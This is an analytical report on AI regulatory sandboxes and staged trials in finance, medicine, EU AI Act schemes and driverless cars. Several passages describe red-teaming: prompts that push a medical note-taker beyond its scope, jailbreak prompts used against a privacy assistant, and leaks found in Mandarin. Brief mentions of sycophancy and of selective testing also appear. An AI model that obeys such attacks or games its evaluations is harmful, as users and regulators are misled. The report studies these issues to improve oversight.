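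Sarro also found that the Canadian regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee the platforms long after the platforms had formally left the sandbox. Arrangements designed for a trial stayed in place while the platforms served the wider public, even though governments usually defend relaxed rules as temporary and affecting few people.

### A sandbox across borders

Many financial products cross borders, and the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, tried to test some of them in several countries at once. It opened applications in October 2020. Firms had to meet the entry criteria of every country where they wanted to test. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and only two reached live testing. Allen notes that no second cohort has followed.

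The separate entry criteria could explain this result on their own, so it is weak evidence for her claim that regulators are reluctant to share what they know. If each of three countries independently accepted 30 per cent of applicants, fewer than 3 per cent would get into all three. In practice, a firm that satisfies one regulator is more likely to satisfy another, but each extra set of criteria still excludes some applicants. With two live tests, the network had little chance of learning how a product's risks differ between countries.

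### The Upstart letter

The United States tried a different approach with an AI lender. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, whose model used education and work history as well as the usual credit records to decide who could borrow and at what rate. Bureau staff said they did not currently intend to recommend action against the company under the law that bans discrimination in lending.

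In return, Upstart had to give the bureau data on the applications it received and explain how it decided which to approve. It also had to report how it limited risks to consumers and whether its model helped people who had struggled to get credit. In 2019 the bureau published some of the results. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. The bureau reported no differences by race, sex or age large enough to require further analysis under the plan it had agreed with the company.

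In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, found a problem by requesting quotes for imaginary borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. A few invented borrowers can't show how a model treats applicants on average, but they can reveal a possible disadvantage to one group that an average across all minority applicants could hide.

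Upstart disputed the group's method but changed the way it used education data. It also agreed to let a law firm examine its model, and in 2021 the firm reported significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. The bureau had required more data than most sandboxes do, but outsiders still found things that its published results had not shown.

The bureau gave Upstart a second letter in November 2020. In June 2022, Upstart asked the bureau to end it because the company wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them. An approval based on one version of a model soon goes out of date if the developer keeps changing the model. The regulator then has to review each major change or accept that its evidence is about an older version.

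The bureau abandoned the whole policy that September after concluding that the programme was ineffective and that some companies had publicly claimed benefits the bureau never gave them. British investors may likewise have taken a place in the FCA's sandbox as an endorsement, and the FCA now advises firms not to apply if an endorsement is mainly what they want. In January 2025 the American bureau brought back no-action letters under a new policy meant to keep a letter from giving one company an advantage over its competitors.

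## What did the UK's medical AI sandbox find?

In 2024 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its public record is much fuller than that of the fintech sandboxes. It includes error rates, the firms' own accounts of their tests, and results for a safeguard that worked in simulated consultations but made no significant difference in real ones.

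The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the first phase, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and covered four products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the second, which began in April 2025 and covered seven. The agency was looking for places where medical device rules fit AI badly, not deciding whether any product was safe enough to sell.

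### How the agency chose products

About 40 developers applied for the first phase during two weeks in autumn 2024. The agency shortlisted nine and accepted five, one of which became insolvent and withdrew. A product had to be innovative, potentially benefit patients, raise a regulatory question and be ready for a trial. Firms that wanted to run their software in the sandbox also had to bring their own data and test systems.

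For the second phase, the agency chose seven of 51 applicants. It picked them as a group so that two or three products would be relevant to each of three problems: keeping a product within its stated purpose, managing updates and monitoring after sale, and measuring the accuracy of AI that analyses patient samples.

Choosing products because they raise an unsolved problem is better for learning than choosing them for their commercial promise. But products also had to be ready for testing, which favoured capable firms. The first phase's independent evaluators found that the firms had already thought hard about their regulatory problems. Developers who have given safety little thought are less likely to apply or be accepted, and their products may fail in different ways.

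### What counted as a test

The Airlock offered three kinds of testing. In a "simulation", experts discussed scenarios in a workshop. In a virtual test, the firm ran its software on a controlled set of data. "Real-world" testing meant running the product where it would be used, or on data from that setting, without letting the results affect anyone's care.

Only three of the seven second-phase products were "multi-environment", meaning that the firm was to use more than one kind of test. They were TORTUS, which writes notes of medical consultations, an NHS England tool that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital, and PANProfiler Colorectal, which looks for signs of certain genetic faults in images of bowel tumours. The other four were "simulation only": a weight-loss coach and tools for diagnosing inherited eye disease, checking skin lesions and examining cancer tissue. The sandbox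 tested these four only through discussion, so it had little chance of exposing a new fault in them. Numan, which makes the weight-loss coach, built a prototype of a future version, but technical problems prevented a live demonstration and nobody assessed its answers for safety.

Even the "multi-environment" label can be misleading. According to the agency's programme report, all three firms carried out real-world testing. But Panakeia, which makes PANProfiler, says in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that it did none. It ran the software on its own systems, using slides from 791 patients at one hospital in Leeds. Panakeia reports that the software detected 97.9 per cent of the positive cases. The company's accuracy figures are consistent with each other only if it excluded the 20 per cent of slides for which the software gave no definite answer.

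The workshops were better suited to finding gaps in the rules. Numan asked participants to consider four versions of its coach, each with more access to personal data than the last. They were comfortable treating general advice on diet and exercise as outside medical regulation, but much less so once the coach began to explain a user's own blood tests, for example by moving from "low iron" to "iron deficiency". Most doubted that a disclaimer would resolve the question. This finding matters for safety if the unclear boundary would let a product give medical advice without the checks that a medical device needs. But it rests on the participants' judgement, and they did not agree on exactly where the boundary lies.

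### A filter and a guardrail

TORTUS produced the most informative results. It transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft a clinical note, which the doctor must review before saving. The NHS was already using it at the time, and its developer, TORTUS AI, had certified it as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, without an outside check. By June 2026 the company was describing it as a Class IIa device, one class higher.

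The tool is meant to record what happened and leave diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. But language models sometimes "hallucinate" statements that nobody made, which could change what a doctor does next. The company called this "scope drift" and tested two safeguards against it. A filter called the Shell compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript doesn't support. The Context Guardrail checks extra text that a doctor types in and is meant to block instructions such as a request to add a diagnosis.

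In the virtual test, the company used 100 simulated consultations and added typed text to each, including prompts designed to push the model outside its purpose. For the real-world test, it built a "shadow run" that passed 580 real consultations through the software again without storing them or affecting the notes doctors used. It ran each consultation with both safeguards off, each one on alone, and both on, so differences between patients could not explain the results. The table shows the share of notes with out-of-scope content.

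| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Filter only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The filter worked in both settings. The guardrail had a statistically significant effect in the simulated consultations but not in the real ones.

The programme report states that out-of-scope content fell from about 39 to 20 per cent with "guardrails active", but also that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in real use. The case study explains this apparent contradiction. The 20 per cent figure comes from runs with both safeguards on, and the filter alone did at least as well, at 17 per cent, so the improvement came from the filter.

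It is still odd that the share fell from 39 to 30 per cent with only the guardrail on. The company's statistical test used a different measure, the average proportion of each note that was out of scope, which barely moved, from 2.9 to 2.8 per cent. The 30 per cent may also be a misprint. For a yes-or-no measure, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 when p is 30 per cent. The case study reports 0.49, which would fit a share of roughly 40 per cent and therefore no improvement.

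The guardrail probably made little difference because doctors typed extra text in only 87 of the real consultations (15 per cent), and the company thinks they rarely try to manipulate the tool. A regulator who saw only the virtual test would therefore overestimate how much the guardrail helps from day to day. The shadow run alone might lead a regulator to conclude wrongly that the guardrail is useless, since 87 consultations are too few to show how well it would stop a rare but serious attempt at misuse.

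### What the 39 per cent means

The company used another language model to judge whether each passage that the transcript did not support could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The 39 per cent is the share of notes with at least one passage that the model judged could do so, not a rate of harm. In one simulated case, the note recorded, without support from the transcript, that the patient had never been exposed to asbestos at work. A doctor who relied on this might overlook an asbestos-related disease. The figures describe drafts, and the study did not measure how many of these errors doctors would have corrected before saving the note.

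The company chose an AI judge partly because time was short, but results from the first phase suggest caution about using one. Philips, which was developing a tool to summarise radiology reports, asked two radiologists whether they agreed with an AI judge's scores. They disagreed with its accuracy scores in 35 of 140 ratings. The judge also gave higher scores to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones. The TORTUS shadow run stored no notes, so clinicians could not go back and check that judge's decisions.

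The large gap between the results with and without the filter is harder to dismiss, because the same judge assessed both. But the filter and the judging process both look for text that the transcript doesn't support, so they may miss some of the same errors, which would make the filter look more effective than it is.

The study also measured only what the notes added, not what they left out. A filter that deletes doubtful statements might also delete true ones, such as an allergy the patient mentioned unclearly. In terms of the four conditions, such a failure could have occurred in the shadow run without anyone noticing.

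Another first-phase product, SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions by looking up official British guidelines. An early version produced no hallucinations in 413 answers but failed to answer 35 questions. ChatGPT-4o answered every question it was given but hallucinated in 6 of 80 answers. After the developer, AutoMedica, improved SmartGuideline, a second test gave each system 436 questions. SmartGuideline had no hallucinations and five omissions, while ChatGPT-4o had 23 hallucinations and three omissions. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations or omissions without causing many more of the other, but they need to count both.

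AutoMedica gave hallucinations the lowest possible score for likelihood. Testing found none in 436 answers, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 145. The test questions also came from the kind of guidance the tool was built to search, so it might do worse on questions the guidelines don't clearly answer. OncoFlow, which looks up guidelines to suggest cancer treatments, had a hallucination rate of 3.4 per cent and tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

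### Whether people keep checking

Many of these products rely on a person to catch their mistakes, but participants in the second-phase workshops expected doctors to check less carefully as they came to trust a tool. This might happen with TORTUS. When both safeguards were on, the transcript or the doctor's typed text supported about 99 per cent of the content in its real-world notes, and a doctor who finds nothing wrong in dozens of notes may start to skim. The participants' prediction is plausible, but they had not measured the effect.

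In the first phase, Newton's Tree, a company that monitors medical AI, studied how staff in Leeds and Glasgow used AI to read chest X-rays. In interim results, the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more often over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions took place at night. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, who worked normal hours.

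According to the case study, the Glasgow trend "may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough thought. In its summary of the study, the agency states more firmly that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance". The evidence supports only the more cautious wording. Each hospital had four readers, so one person could have produced much of the trend, and the study can't separate inexperience from tiredness. The readers may also have learned that the AI was usually right. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to count how often readers accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong.

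Workshop participants suggested tracking how long doctors spend reviewing each output and how much of it they change. These measures are easy to collect, but a doctor who reviews notes faster may be getting careless or getting better at reviewing. The MHRA recommends that after a product goes on sale, firms keep checking whether human oversight still works.

### Averages and thresholds

A good overall score can hide poor results for some patients, just as the average effect of China's county fiscal reform hid losses in poorer counties. DeepX Health, which makes the skin lesion tool, raised this problem at the workshops because British data include few images of darker skin, on which such a tool might do worse. Participants discussed whether foreign or synthetic data could fill the gap, and how to improve results for one group without worsening them for another. The risk was already known,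 and the sandbox did not measure whether the tool performed worse on darker skin.

Workshop participants also discussed when a change in performance should trigger action. A firm with a million results can show that a fall in accuracy from 95.0 to 94.8 per cent is statistically significant, even if it makes little difference to patients. With only 20 patients, a dangerous fall could look like chance. The makers of Eye2Gene, the eye disease tool, have to work with small samples because the diseases are rare and genetic tests often can't confirm the diagnosis. Octopath, the cancer tissue tool, detected about 91 per cent of what it was looking for, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week. The MHRA therefore advises firms to base thresholds on clinical importance as well as statistical significance.

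A single error rate also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong dose. Some of the agency's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they could not guarantee this for their own notes. The advisers proposed combining the frequency of errors with their severity. The TORTUS study did not compare the tool's errors with those in doctors' own notes.

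### Firms testing their own products

The Airlock does better on the third condition, reporting, than the other sandboxes described so far. The agency named the product when it published the guardrail's disappointing result, and it gave enough detail for outsiders to question the figures. TORTUS AI's summary of the same research on its website mentions the filter's success but not the guardrail.

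But the agency depended on the firms for its evidence. In the second phase, it helped shape the questions and advised on methods, while the firms ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results. In the first phase, its team did not review the firms' technical files or see the data they used for testing. The MHRA considers this appropriate because the Airlock was exploring regulatory problems, not certifying products. However, it means a firm could leave out an unwelcome result, or not run the test that would have produced one, and the regulator might not know. Nothing in the reports suggests that any firm did so.

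The second-phase engagement was also short, at six months, with about five for virtual and real-world testing and one for analysis. The Airlock's technical experts thought that testing alone should take six to twelve months. A longer test could follow the same doctors for a year to see whether they still caught the tool's mistakes as often as they did in the first month. Participants also told the independent evaluators that they wanted the work to produce clearer regulatory guidance.

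## What have other AI sandboxes reported?

Britain chose to open the AI Airlock, but the EU's AI Act requires every member state to run or share an AI sandbox. Articles 57 and 58 set out who may enter a sandbox and what the authority must do if a test reveals a danger.

### What the EU's rules require

Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, any developer that meets a sandbox's entry criteria can apply, and those criteria must be transparent and fair. A developer can apply together with an organisation that plans to use the system, such as a hospital or a bank. The authority has three months to decide, and small firms normally pay nothing. However, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that some critics doubt small firms have the legal expertise to get through the process.

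The firm and the authority then agree a plan for the tests, which may take place in real-world conditions. The system must not be on the market yet, which limits what a sandbox can find. An EU sandbox would probably have had to turn away TORTUS unless the company presented it as a new version, because the NHS was already using it when the Airlock tested it.

The amended Article 57 of the EU AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires authorities to help sandbox participants identify risks, in particular to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a test reveals a significant risk, the firm must reduce it, and the authority can suspend or end the test if that is impossible. But authorities must also use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", so an official who sees a borderline fault has instructions that favour both stopping the test and continuing it.

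Participants' protection from administrative fines covers breaches of the AI Act. It extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance. A firm whose chatbot misled customers could still face a fine under consumer law if the consumer authority had not been involved.

The Regulatory Review reports criticism that keeping firms liable for damage could deter developers from joining. Without that liability, though, people harmed in a test would bear the losses. Combining liability with protection from fines also supports learning, because firms can report a breach to the regulator without being fined and still have a reason to prevent injuries. However, this combination may lead firms to propose gentler tests that are less likely to reveal a fault.

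At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results. Officials who later check whether the product complies with the Act must take the report "positively into account", so the firm has a reason to want a favourable one. Even the European Commission and the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate their work, can see an exit report only if the firm agrees. Other countries may still learn of a serious fault through the authority's annual report.

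### A deadline a year later

The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox. According to Marcelin, Ahern found in August 2025 that only Spain had a working one. Five other countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and most of the rest had not said what they planned. Nine months later, still only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation, according to The Regulatory Review. The EU then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

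The new date leaves little time before the rules that the sandboxes are meant to clarify take effect. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A country could open its sandbox on the last permitted day, take the full three months to answer its first applicant, and admit the firm a month before the December rules begin. Testing would have barely started by the time those rules applied, whereas countries that open earlier will have more to tell firms.

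The Commission must also adopt an implementing act setting detailed common rules on entry, procedure and supervision. It published a draft in December 2025 and asked for comments by January. The EU's data protection supervisor sent formal comments on 6 March (EDPS (2026)). In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, a paper from October, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) still refer to the act as a draft.

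Under the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), sandbox participation should focus on legal uncertainty. This would help authorities find gaps in the rules, but it is a poor way to find faults in products. For example, a recruitment tool's duties under the Act might be clear, but the tool could still reject good candidates who took a career break. A sandbox that ranked applications by legal uncertainty would have little reason to admit the tool.

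Countries may also apply different standards. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that developers might choose the less strict sandboxes. The law adds to this incentive, because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect throughout the EU. Common rules could reduce the problem, which makes their delay more harmful.

The 2026 amendments also make sandboxes less necessary for some firms. Developers of high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment could already test them in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The European Union has now extended this option to AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices. These tests need a plan and safeguards, but firms do not have to work through the results with officials, as they would in a sandbox.

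The same amendments allow the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to open a sandbox at EU level. It would cover systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. These products can reach tens of millions of people soon after launch, so catching a fault early would matter more than in most national schemes.

The principles that EU governments agreed on 4 December 2026 apply to sandboxes in every field. The Commission proposed them in September, and *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as non-binding. The Brussels Times reports that the agreed principles include guidance on collecting and analysing the results of sandbox experiments, and encourage governments to write joint guidance on evaluating the schemes. If governments follow this advice, later researchers will have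 better evidence than the funding and survival figures available for fintech. But the principles also call for protecting confidential information, and they do not specify how much a firm may withhold.

### Spain's 12 high-risk systems

Spain began its sandbox well before the deadline. Its government invited applications between 23 December 2024 and 23 January 2025 and promised to turn the sandbox's conclusions into technical guides (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2024). It accepted 12 of the 44 applications it received (Ground News, 2025). All 12 were for high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*, 2025).

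A mistake in these fields can deprive someone of a job or a benefit, so Spain's sandbox included products that could do harm. But the trial mainly tested the law. Under the decree that created the scheme, participants assessed whether their own systems met the requirements, and the government studied how workable the requirements were. Officials also looked at the firms' plans for monitoring their systems after sale. A developer that checks its own system against a list of duties may find a fault, particularly if the list makes it test accuracy for different groups of people, but it is less likely to find a fault it hasn't thought to look for.

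The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, after 11 of the 12 systems had completed it, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The twelfth could as easily have dropped out for commercial reasons as for a safety problem. It could still be the most informative of the 12, since a firm that finds it can't meet a requirement has learned something about its product or about the rule.

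The main output is a set of 16 guides to complying with the Act, which AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, published in December 2025. An introductory guide illustrates the duties with example systems and explains which guide covers which obligation. The guides appeared ten months before the first official European standard for the Act, which covers quality management, so firms had something to work from while most standards were missing. They are also useful to companies that never entered the sandbox. However, they came out six months before the sandbox closed, so anything participants learned in the second half of the trial will have to go into the updates the agency has promised.

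A guide explains what a firm should check, but not how often the 12 systems failed such checks, which is what a hospital or employer buying a similar system would most like to know.

### An assistant that failed its first test

An EU-funded project called EUSAiR ran trial sandboxes from October 2025 to April 2026 to help countries prepare for their own. In one, outside testers found a fault in a product.

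The product was an Italian start-up's assistant, based on a language model, that helped organisations write data protection impact assessments, which set out the privacy risks of a planned use of personal data. Users conversed with it in English, French or Italian. A research institute in Luxembourg tested it, and the EUSAiR consortium played the part of the regulator.

The testers used StrongREJECT, a public collection of prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. According to Buscemi and colleagues, who include members of the testing team, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. After the start-up added safeguards, the testers ran the prompts again and the assistant resisted them better. Legal experts then considered the remaining risk, and the results went into an appendix to the exit report.

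The pilot met all four conditions for a usable safety lesson, since the developer changed the product before launch. Testers played the attackers, so no members of the public had to take part.

But the paper doesn't give the share of attacks that succeeded before or after the change, so readers can't judge how much safer the assistant became. The second test also used the same collection of attacks as the first. Suppose 60 of 300 known attacks succeed against an assistant, and its developer adds a filter that blocks 50 of them by their wording. When the test is repeated, the failure rate will fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, even if attacks with new wording succeed as often as before. To rule this out, the testers would have to hold back some attacks until the developer had finished the repairs.

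This product may also have a worse danger than manipulation by users. If the assistant overlooks a privacy risk, an honest organisation could start collecting data it should have left alone. The testers did run a second test, built for this product, of how well different models completed the assessments in different languages, but the paper doesn't report the results.

In the sandboxes Buscemi and colleagues have in mind, the technical tester chooses the tests in consultation with the developer, and the regulator can insist on a minimum set. A developer with a say in the choice can make its product look good by leaving out a test, without misreporting anything. The researchers' software addresses this by listing the chosen tests in the final report, but a regulator can spot omissions only if it knows which tests that kind of product should face.

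The software also uses a language model to draft a profile of each product, which then guides the choice of tests. In internal use, the drafts sometimes gave the wrong sector or left out groups the product would affect. A person can correct the profile, but if nobody adds a missing group, a relevant test could be left out, and the final report would not show that anything was wrong.

### Legal advice in Germany and Norway

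Germany simulated its AI sandbox before opening it. According to ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre on digitalisation, the simulation used two medical AI products to work out what companies expect, which services a sandbox should offer and how it should be organised. Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) stresses that authorities must cooperate closely where the AI Act overlaps with the rules for a particular industry. The agency expects firms to benefit most from the exit report, which may speed up the approval of their products. These lessons are about running a sandbox rather than about AI safety, though they should spare later participants some confusion.

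Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox since 2021, when it chose its first four projects from 25 applications. It gives only legal advice, but it publishes a report on each project, so outsiders can follow its reasoning.

In one early project, the national welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. Datatilsynet thought the agency could use such predictions to support its caseworkers, but was less certain that the law allowed it to build the model from people's records. Raising this legal question protects people's privacy if it stops an unlawful use of their data, but it does not show how often the predictions would be wrong.

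A later Norwegian project found something closer to a product fault. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology examined Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that British departments tried out mainly to see how much time it saved. Copilot can search every file its user has permission to open, so if an organisation has been careless with permissions, an employee who asks an innocent question may be shown a colleague's confidential details. Those files were already accessible before Copilot, but few people would have stumbled on them. A trial that measures time saved is unlikely to record such disclosures.

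### Outside testers in Singapore

Singapore's 2025 AI assurance pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications, including the documents and instructions the organisations had added, because a model that behaves well alone can fail once it has access to a company's files. Testing a complete application in several languages exposed the chatbot that leaked confidential information in Mandarin.

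The pilot also showed that organisations rarely had suitable test data and often had to create it. Testers who used a language model to score the answers needed people to check its scores, as Philips found with its radiology summaries in the Airlock. Participants had volunteered to let outsiders test their products, so they were probably more careful than the average company, and the faults they found may be more common elsewhere.

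The table compares these five trials.

| Trial | Selection | Test | Main fault or lesson | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12 of 44 applicants, all high-risk | Firms assessed their own systems against the AI Act | How to meet the Act's requirements | 16 guides |
| EUSAiR pilot | One start-up's assistant | Outside testers used known attacks | Assistant gave way to some attacks | Exit report and a research paper |
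| Germany | Two medical use cases | Simulated sandbox procedure | How authorities should organise a sandbox | Final report |
| Norway | First four projects from 25 applicants | Mostly legal analysis | When the law allows the use of personal data | A report on each project |
| Singapore | 17 organisations that volunteered | Specialist firms tested complete applications | Chatbot leaked information in Mandarin | Public report |

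By this rough count, two of the five trials mainly found product faults, and three mainly clarified law or procedure. A percentage of individual lessons would mean little, because one of Spain's guides may contain dozens of recommendations, while the EUSAiR pilot's most important result was a single fault. The first two trials brought in outside testers to attack or question a working product. The other three spent most of their effort on documents and discussion, so they could hardly have found as many faults.

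To get more lessons of the first kind, regulators can follow the advice of CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, to choose projects partly for how much they could teach and to publish exit reports or summaries. CIPL also wants robust protection for commercially sensitive information. A summary could satisfy both aims by describing the type of fault, how often it occurred and what fixed it, without naming the firm.

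### Banks in Hong Kong and Britain

Two financial regulators have gone further towards testing AI in working businesses. In December 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority announced the first 15 projects in its generative AI sandbox. They came from ten banks and included tools for managing risk, detecting fraud and serving customers. Like the sandbox of China's central bank, the scheme works through established institutions, so it reveals little about how the same tools might fail at a small lender.

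In Britain, the FCA started AI Live Testing in 2025 for firms ready to use AI with customers. The first participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The scheme lets the regulator observe large firms, which its fintech sandbox tended to leave out. Large banks also have enough customers for an uncommon error to occur within a few months. But a bank that judges an AI assistant by customer satisfaction could repeat OpenAI's mistake with sycophancy.

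### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's AI office negotiates exemptions from state rules with each company separately. In January 2026 it began a trial with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

This is a staged trial with a built-in check, so it should expose common mistakes before they reach many patients. But by the rule of three, even if doctors found nothing wrong in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. The early patients may also include few of those most at risk, such as people who now need a lower dose because their kidneys have weakened since their last prescription. Continued spot checks, with extra attention to such patients, would reduce the uncertainty.

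Utah's trial is also the best kind of case for relaxing a rule, because if the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription renewal, an exemption is the only way to find out how an AI system performs alone. The EUSAiR and Singapore pilots revealed faults without exempting anyone from a safety rule.

### The dispute over the SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to bring waivers to the federal level. An AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hindered its product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

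Supporters argue that many federal rules predate modern AI and that agencies take years to rewrite them. A waiver would let a company try its product now and give Congress evidence about which rules to change. The bill provides for reports to Congress on the results.

Critics object that a company could get the waiver before showing that its product was safe. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the bill would turn Americans into test subjects. The possible length of the waivers adds to this concern, because a company with a ten-year exemption could build a national business on it, and officials would then find it hard to restore the rule even if the evidence showed problems. Canada's sandbox arrangements for crypto platforms also outlasted the trial.

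Both sides could accept some waivers if they agreed on the evidence required. A company might first have to test its product in simulation, then limit the number of customers and report every serious error, and renewal would depend on the results. The bill's supporters would say these conditions bring back the delay it is meant to remove, but for a product like Doctronic's, reviewing the first few hundred cases takes far less time than rewriting a federal rule.

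The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

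## What did staged permits for driverless cars reveal?

Driverless cars are the longest real-world test of whether a staged trial can expose an AI system's faults. California has let companies test them on public roads under permits since 2014, and several Chinese cities run their own pilots. Both began with small fleets and now include commercial robotaxi services, so it is possible to see which faults appeared before the expansion and which came later.

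### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a trained driver at the wheel, for testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and for "deployment", which lets a company charge the public for rides. The two driverless permits date from 2018. By June 2026, 36 companies could test with a driver, six had received a permit to test without one, and three had received a driverless deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

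Until 28 April 2026, the rules did not require companies to take these steps in order. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a driver and then without one, and complete 50,000 miles in each phase for an ordinary car. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe. The DMV receives a description of this argument but not all the evidence behind it.

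### Why the state dropped disengagement reports

From 2014, companies with testing permits had to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurs when the automated system fails, or when safety requires the human driver to take over. The number is easy to misread. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. One drives in quiet suburbs, tells its drivers to wait until the last moment before taking over, and reports ten disengagements. The other drives in a busy city centre, tells its drivers to take over as soon as they have any doubt, and reports 100. The second company looks ten times worse, although its drivers take fewer risks and its engineers learn more about difficult streets.

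A company could also improve its figures without improving its cars. It decided whether a takeover had been necessary for safety, and it could move its hardest tests to private roads, other states or simulations, which the figures did not cover. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

The 2018 rules did not require a company with a deployment permit to send the DMV disengagement or crash reports, even though far more people were now exposed to its cars. In practice, the DMV still received crash data, and from 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required crash reports regardless of which permit a company held.

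The April 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says these reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights" and that commenters wanted to avoid reporting routine takeovers. Companies must now report crashes, system failures, the miles they drive, and every "immobilization", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. During testing, they must also report hard braking.

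The rules define hard braking by exact thresholds for deceleration and speed, so companies have less room for judgement. But the rules count it only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes many city streets. A takeover counts only if it follows a system failure. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, and the driver takes the wheel, a company might decide it has nothing to report.

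### Faults that appeared early

Small fleets exposed some faults. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly briefing, tiny rounding errors had caused the software to miscalculate the car's position. The automated system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, Pony.ai corrected the code, and the recall covered only three vehicles. The case met all four conditions for a usable safety lesson while the fleet was still tiny.

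San Francisco also had early warning of a problem with how the cars behaved in traffic. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject a request from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to offer commercial rides throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some of them for hours. The authority thought many more stops went unreported, because most known ones happened late at night, when few people were around. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city also asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before any expansion.

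The commission nevertheless approved round-the-clock commercial service in August 2023 for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. People had reported the blocking problem well before the expansion, but their reports did not change the decision.

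### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would not have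 driven on.

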